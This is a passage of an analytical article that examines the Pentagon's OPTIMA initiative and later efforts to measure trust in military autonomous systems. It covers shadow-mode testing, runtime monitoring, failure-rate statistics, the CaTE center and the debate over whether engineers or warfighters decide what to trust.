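This is more informative than an acceptance rate because the coordinator can see which answers differ and why. But if the person and the machine make the same mistake, such as taking a friendly drone for a hostile one, the comparison won't reveal it, and someone needs to know the true answer to catch it.

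Tschan and colleagues had chosen a simple example and built a rudimentary application. They were still working on a Level 0 demonstration in a real technical field and on moving the software to another field. They planned to run operations and replace the human coordinator with software later. The slides include no measurement of whether users came to trust the software more, or more accurately.

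The Aerospace slides show that OPTIMA had at least some money, but its total budget is unclear. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Applied Research for the Advancement of S&T Priorities* (2023) requested $66.9 million for research shared among the services, and autonomy was one of the eligible subjects. The request doesn't mention OPTIMA, which may have drawn on another account.

The department kept working on measurement. Under Kimberly Sablon, who later held the combined post for trusted AI and autonomy, it began setting up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to help the armed forces assess AI systems, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*.

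## Do his answers to the skeptics hold up?

At the September 2022 conference, Riddick described three objections people kept raising to his work. They told him that constant monitoring would slow autonomy down, that he couldn't measure trust, and that the word had hundreds of definitions. He answered each one briefly, and later work by the Pentagon and outside researchers makes it possible to test those answers.

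### Shadow mode

Riddick said he "wholeheartedly" disagreed that monitoring would slow autonomy down, and he cited Tesla as evidence. According to DefenseScoop, Tesla runs new driving software in what it calls "shadow mode". The software runs in the background of a car, receives live data and works out what it would do, but doesn't control anything. Engineers then use the record to judge how it would have driven the car.

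Suppose a soldier is driving a supply truck while new software runs in shadow mode. The soldier brakes for a ditch, and engineers see from the record that the software would have kept going. They have found a fault without wrecking a truck, and they can collect thousands of hours of such comparisons from ordinary driving.

This is mostly right as a reply about observation. The truck reacts as quickly as before because nothing waits for the background program, and development may go faster because the data come from trips the truck was making anyway. But a second program needs computing power and electricity, which a small drone may not be able to spare, and someone has to recover the recordings and decide whether the driver or the software was right.

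The bigger problem is that the background program's choices don't affect what happens next. Suppose the software has a slight bias that would move the truck 10 centimeters to the left every second. The soldier keeps the truck in the middle of the track, so the software starts each second from a good position and its error looks trivial. If the software were driving, the truck could be a meter off course after ten seconds, with a view of the track that the software never had to handle in shadow mode. An enemy would also respond to what a drone did, so shadow mode can't show how the enemy would have responded to the software's choices. Shadow mode is therefore better evidence for a task like identifying vehicles in images than for steering or fighting.

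Tesla is also an awkward example for a program about trust. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, accuse the company of maximizing public trust instead of matching it to what its cars could do. They note that in early 2022 people trusted Tesla more than any other company to build safe autonomous vehicles, and that its cars accounted for 91% of self-driving-related crashes. The crash share is weak evidence because it depends on how many Teslas were on the road and how fully each company reported its crashes. But shadow mode checks the software and can't prevent drivers from relying on that software too much.

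### From watching to controlling

In the same answer, Riddick went beyond monitoring programs to imagine ones that would intervene. These future layers of software "dedicated to trust" would be separate AIs used only "to control trusted behavior of the autonomy". Such a layer would apply the brakes if the driving software steered the truck toward the ditch.

Tesla's experience with shadow mode doesn't show that this would work. Shadow mode adds no delay because it has no control, whereas a layer that must approve each action adds at least a short one. The layer can also do harm by allowing a bad action or blocking a good one. If it wrongly blocked one safe action in 1,000 and a drone took 500 actions per flight, about 39% of flights would include at least one wrongful block. A surveillance drone might recover easily, but an interceptor with a few seconds to hit a missile might not have time.

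The idea is still reasonable. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends "runtime assurance" and defines the related practice of runtime monitoring as observing a system in operation to determine whether it meets a specification of correct behavior. A simple layer that enforces a few limits could be much easier to test than the software it supervises. It might also speed up approval, if commanders would accept complicated software inside well-tested limits. But Riddick described the layers as AIs themselves, so someone would also have to establish how far to trust them.

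### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a machine completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

More generally, after a run of trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Showing that a machine fails no more than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 clean trials, and once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Shadow mode could help collect that many trials, but they would show only what the software would have done next, not how a whole mission would have ended.

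The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which the machine will operate. Ten runs along the same track on the same afternoon may reveal little more than one run. If the 300 trials were 30 groups of near-identical runs, the limit could be closer to 10% than 1%. In combat, a thousand drones with the same software may share a flaw and fail together.

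Representative trials are even harder to arrange. The Department of Defense estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, threats and other conditions an autonomous system may encounter could easily number in the billions or trillions. Adversaries also hide their plans and capabilities and mislead anyone studying them. Once an enemy discovers that a certain pattern of netting confuses a drone, the drone will encounter that pattern far more often than it did in testing.

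The Patriot air defense system shows how this can go wrong. According to Razin and Alexander, the Army tested it before the 2003 invasion of Iraq with a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features the tests had not included. Patriot shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

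If there were 20,000 sorties, two mistakes would be one in 10,000. Even 300 perfectly representative trials would have had only a 3% chance of revealing a fault that rare. The rate per encounter was probably higher, since not every aircraft flew near a Patriot battery. The crews had time to stop both engagements but didn't, because their training taught them to trust the system. A useful metric would have needed to cover the crews as well as the missiles.

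### Ethics as "1s and 0s"

Riddick also wanted to build ethics and responsible AI "as 1s and 0s into the machine intelligence". This can work for rules that software can check against information it already has. For example, software can stop a weapon from firing outside a mapped area, after a time limit, or without an operator's authorization code, and engineers can test each of these rules.

Other rules are easy to code but depend on what the machine perceives. "Do not fire if a civilian is within 50 meters" could be a single line. But if the machine mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle, the check will find no civilian and the weapon may fire.

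Some rules need human judgment. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A programmer could assign numbers to the harm and the advantage, but someone would still have to decide how much the advantage was worth, and that value could change within an hour.

In another example, from the Department of Defense, commanders want a system for an upcoming operation where it could save lives, but it has misbehaved several times and testers haven't tried it in some of the expected conditions. No rule programmed into the system can settle whether to send it. Three years after Riddick's remarks, the department acknowledged that it had no clear standards for implementing or testing its five ethical principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) in autonomous systems. "Governable"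 is perhaps the easiest to turn into code, since it includes letting people switch off a system that misbehaves.

DefenseScoop's *Inside the DOD's trusted AI and autonomy tech review* reports that a senior defense official suggested a different approach, "constitutional AI", after a Pentagon technology review in June 2023. The system evaluates its own outputs against a written set of principles. These could include principles that nobody can reduce to a simple check, but testers would then have to find out how well the system interprets them.

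### Can anyone measure trust?

Riddick said that neuroscientists in particular had told him he couldn't measure trust and didn't know what to measure. He thought he could, with metrics chosen for each system and mission.

Razin and Alexander support his position. They count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems, and recommend combining surveys with physiological signs and observations of behavior, because surveys capture only what people are aware of. They argue that trustworthiness is a simpler concept than trust but is often harder to measure.

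However, an existing measure can be a poor one, as Army researchers found when they wrote a trust questionnaire for soldiers using armed drones and four-legged robots. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report collecting data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop war game to live fire. Existing questionnaires came mostly from civilians or from young military personnel with little field experience. The new one asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties.

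The researchers then ran a factor analysis on answers from three of the events to find groups of questions whose answers rose and fell together. If the questionnaire measures trust, those groups should make sense. Three of the four roughly did. They covered whether the machine followed the mission plan and worked properly, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and suspected that a few confusing questions were part of the reason.

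The failure shows that the neuroscientists had a point about knowing what to measure, but it doesn't prove them right, because this was an early version. The live-fire event also showed how much depends on the machines themselves. The drone exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and because of a malfunction, only four of six soldiers completed a round of practice with the armed robot.

On definitions, Riddick answered that he was talking about "operational trust" and "mission autonomy". Narrowing the subject this way is fair. A doctor can judge whether a patient is fit for surgery without settling what health is, and the Pentagon can choose one definition of trust in technology even though Razin and Alexander counted more than 100 academic ones. But Riddick didn't define operational trust in those remarks.

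The choice matters because different definitions need different evidence. According to *Principles into Practice*, Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish trust based on predictable behavior from the trust between people, which involves understanding each other's values and dispositions. They argue that predictability may be enough for simple tools, but not in war, which is too changeable. A record of successful missions measures predictability, but a commander couldn't necessarily infer from it what a drone would do in an unforeseen situation.

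*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) also emphasizes that trust changes with experience, and that a machine's trustworthiness changes when its software or surroundings do. A score from one exercise could be out of date by the next.

### The Pentagon's later work

Kimberly Sablon, Riddick's successor, announced the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) at the June 2023 review. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute leads it, and the Pentagon set aside about $20 million for the pilot, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. The center was set up to develop standard ways to provide evidence about a system and calibrate people's trust in it. The soldier questionnaire was part of this effort.

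These aims are close to OPTIMA's, but Sablon put more emphasis on training. Riddick had rejected the idea that trust would simply develop over time, whereas Sablon told DefenseScoop that it "happens naturally when warfighters are training together". Sablon's slides in *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, from the Office of the Deputy Technology Officer for Critical Technologies, also list warfighter training as a requirement for the center. Riddick's route from metrics to purchases had no step after delivery, and such training would supply one.

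Progress toward standards was slow. In April 2024, almost two years after the Purdue summit, Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* stated that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. A year later the center published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, emphasizing "system trustworthiness and operator trust", according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026).

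The CDAO, the Pentagon's data and AI office, separately asked companies for tools to measure users' trust. Its call, described in DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*, drew distinctions that a single trust score would miss, such as between being confident that a system is accurate and merely hoping that it will work. The office also wanted to know whether distrust was the opposite of trust or something separate, and whether the evidence justified users' trust. Riddick had predicted this kind of market for small companies, but the office was still asking basic questions about what to measure.

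The September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems came from Riddick's old office. It distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, calls for more than questionnaires to judge how people and machines work together, and describes the Pentagon's measures of such teams as not yet "comprehensive or mature".

One passage in it is a problem for Riddick's plan to write metrics into contracts. In a discussion of how to write lasting policy, the Department of Defense cites Goodhart's Law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The invented truck, for example, must give its crew 20 seconds' warning before they need to take over. A contractor could meet that requirement by making the truck issue warnings constantly, until the crew learned to ignore them. The Pentagon would also have to check the number of false warnings, and keep checking whether the trucks still delivered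 more supplies.

There is little sign that OPTIMA directly shaped any of this. It doesn't appear in Carnegie Mellon's announcement, Sablon's slides, the Army paper, the reports on the center's launch or DefenseScoop's account of the call to industry. It is unclear whether the center's own guidebook cites the initiative. The 2025 guidebook doesn't include OPTIMA or Riddick in its references, or OPTIMA in its list of acronyms. It does cite a 2017 paper on trust in human-machine teams by Kristin Schaefer, who appears to be the Army researcher from the Purdue panel. Some of the research behind OPTIMA therefore remained in use, but it was older than the initiative.

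### Who decides what to trust?

Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official who works for an advocacy group on AI policy, challenged the idea that the research and engineering office should define trust in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (November 2025). He compares three groups that might define it. Engineers would stress technical assurance and security, but could produce brittle systems. Lawyers and compliance officials would want explanations and a human to hold responsible. The people who use the systems would judge them by whether they were worth using in combat, and Plummer thinks this should be the deciding standard.

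He wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production or operational use. The head of the CDAO would settle disputes between the competing definitions, and could hold back a program if operators lacked confidence in it. He also suggests asking whether a system works when communications are poor, whether it reduces the operator's mental workload, whether people can connect it to other command post systems without an engineering degree, and whether it fails gracefully.

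Riddick has a good answer to part of this. Most of these questions are about how the machine performs, and engineers can help turn them into measurements. Operators also can't count on seeing rare failures themselves. A unit that flies a drone 50 times without trouble may trust it completely, but a drone that fails on average once in 200 flights has about a 78% chance of completing 50 flights without a failure.

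Confidence alone is not a safe guide either. The Patriot crews trusted their system. Razin and Alexander cite an experiment with simulated emergencies in which people followed robots out of buildings even after seeing the robots make mistakes that could have killed someone.

But Plummer identifies a gap in Riddick's approach. He argues that the Pentagon tends to favor whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a program review, and an initiative built around numbers is especially vulnerable to that tendency. Riddick's safeguard was to link each metric to operational effectiveness, but the public accounts of OPTIMA describe no trials that established this link. The Purdue attendance list included no combat units, and the process Riddick described for getting from metrics to purchases had no step where operators could reject a machine.

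The two approaches would work better together. Engineers could require enough trials to find a drone that fails once in 200 flights, and operators could reject a drone that had an excellent test record but was too confusing to use under fire.
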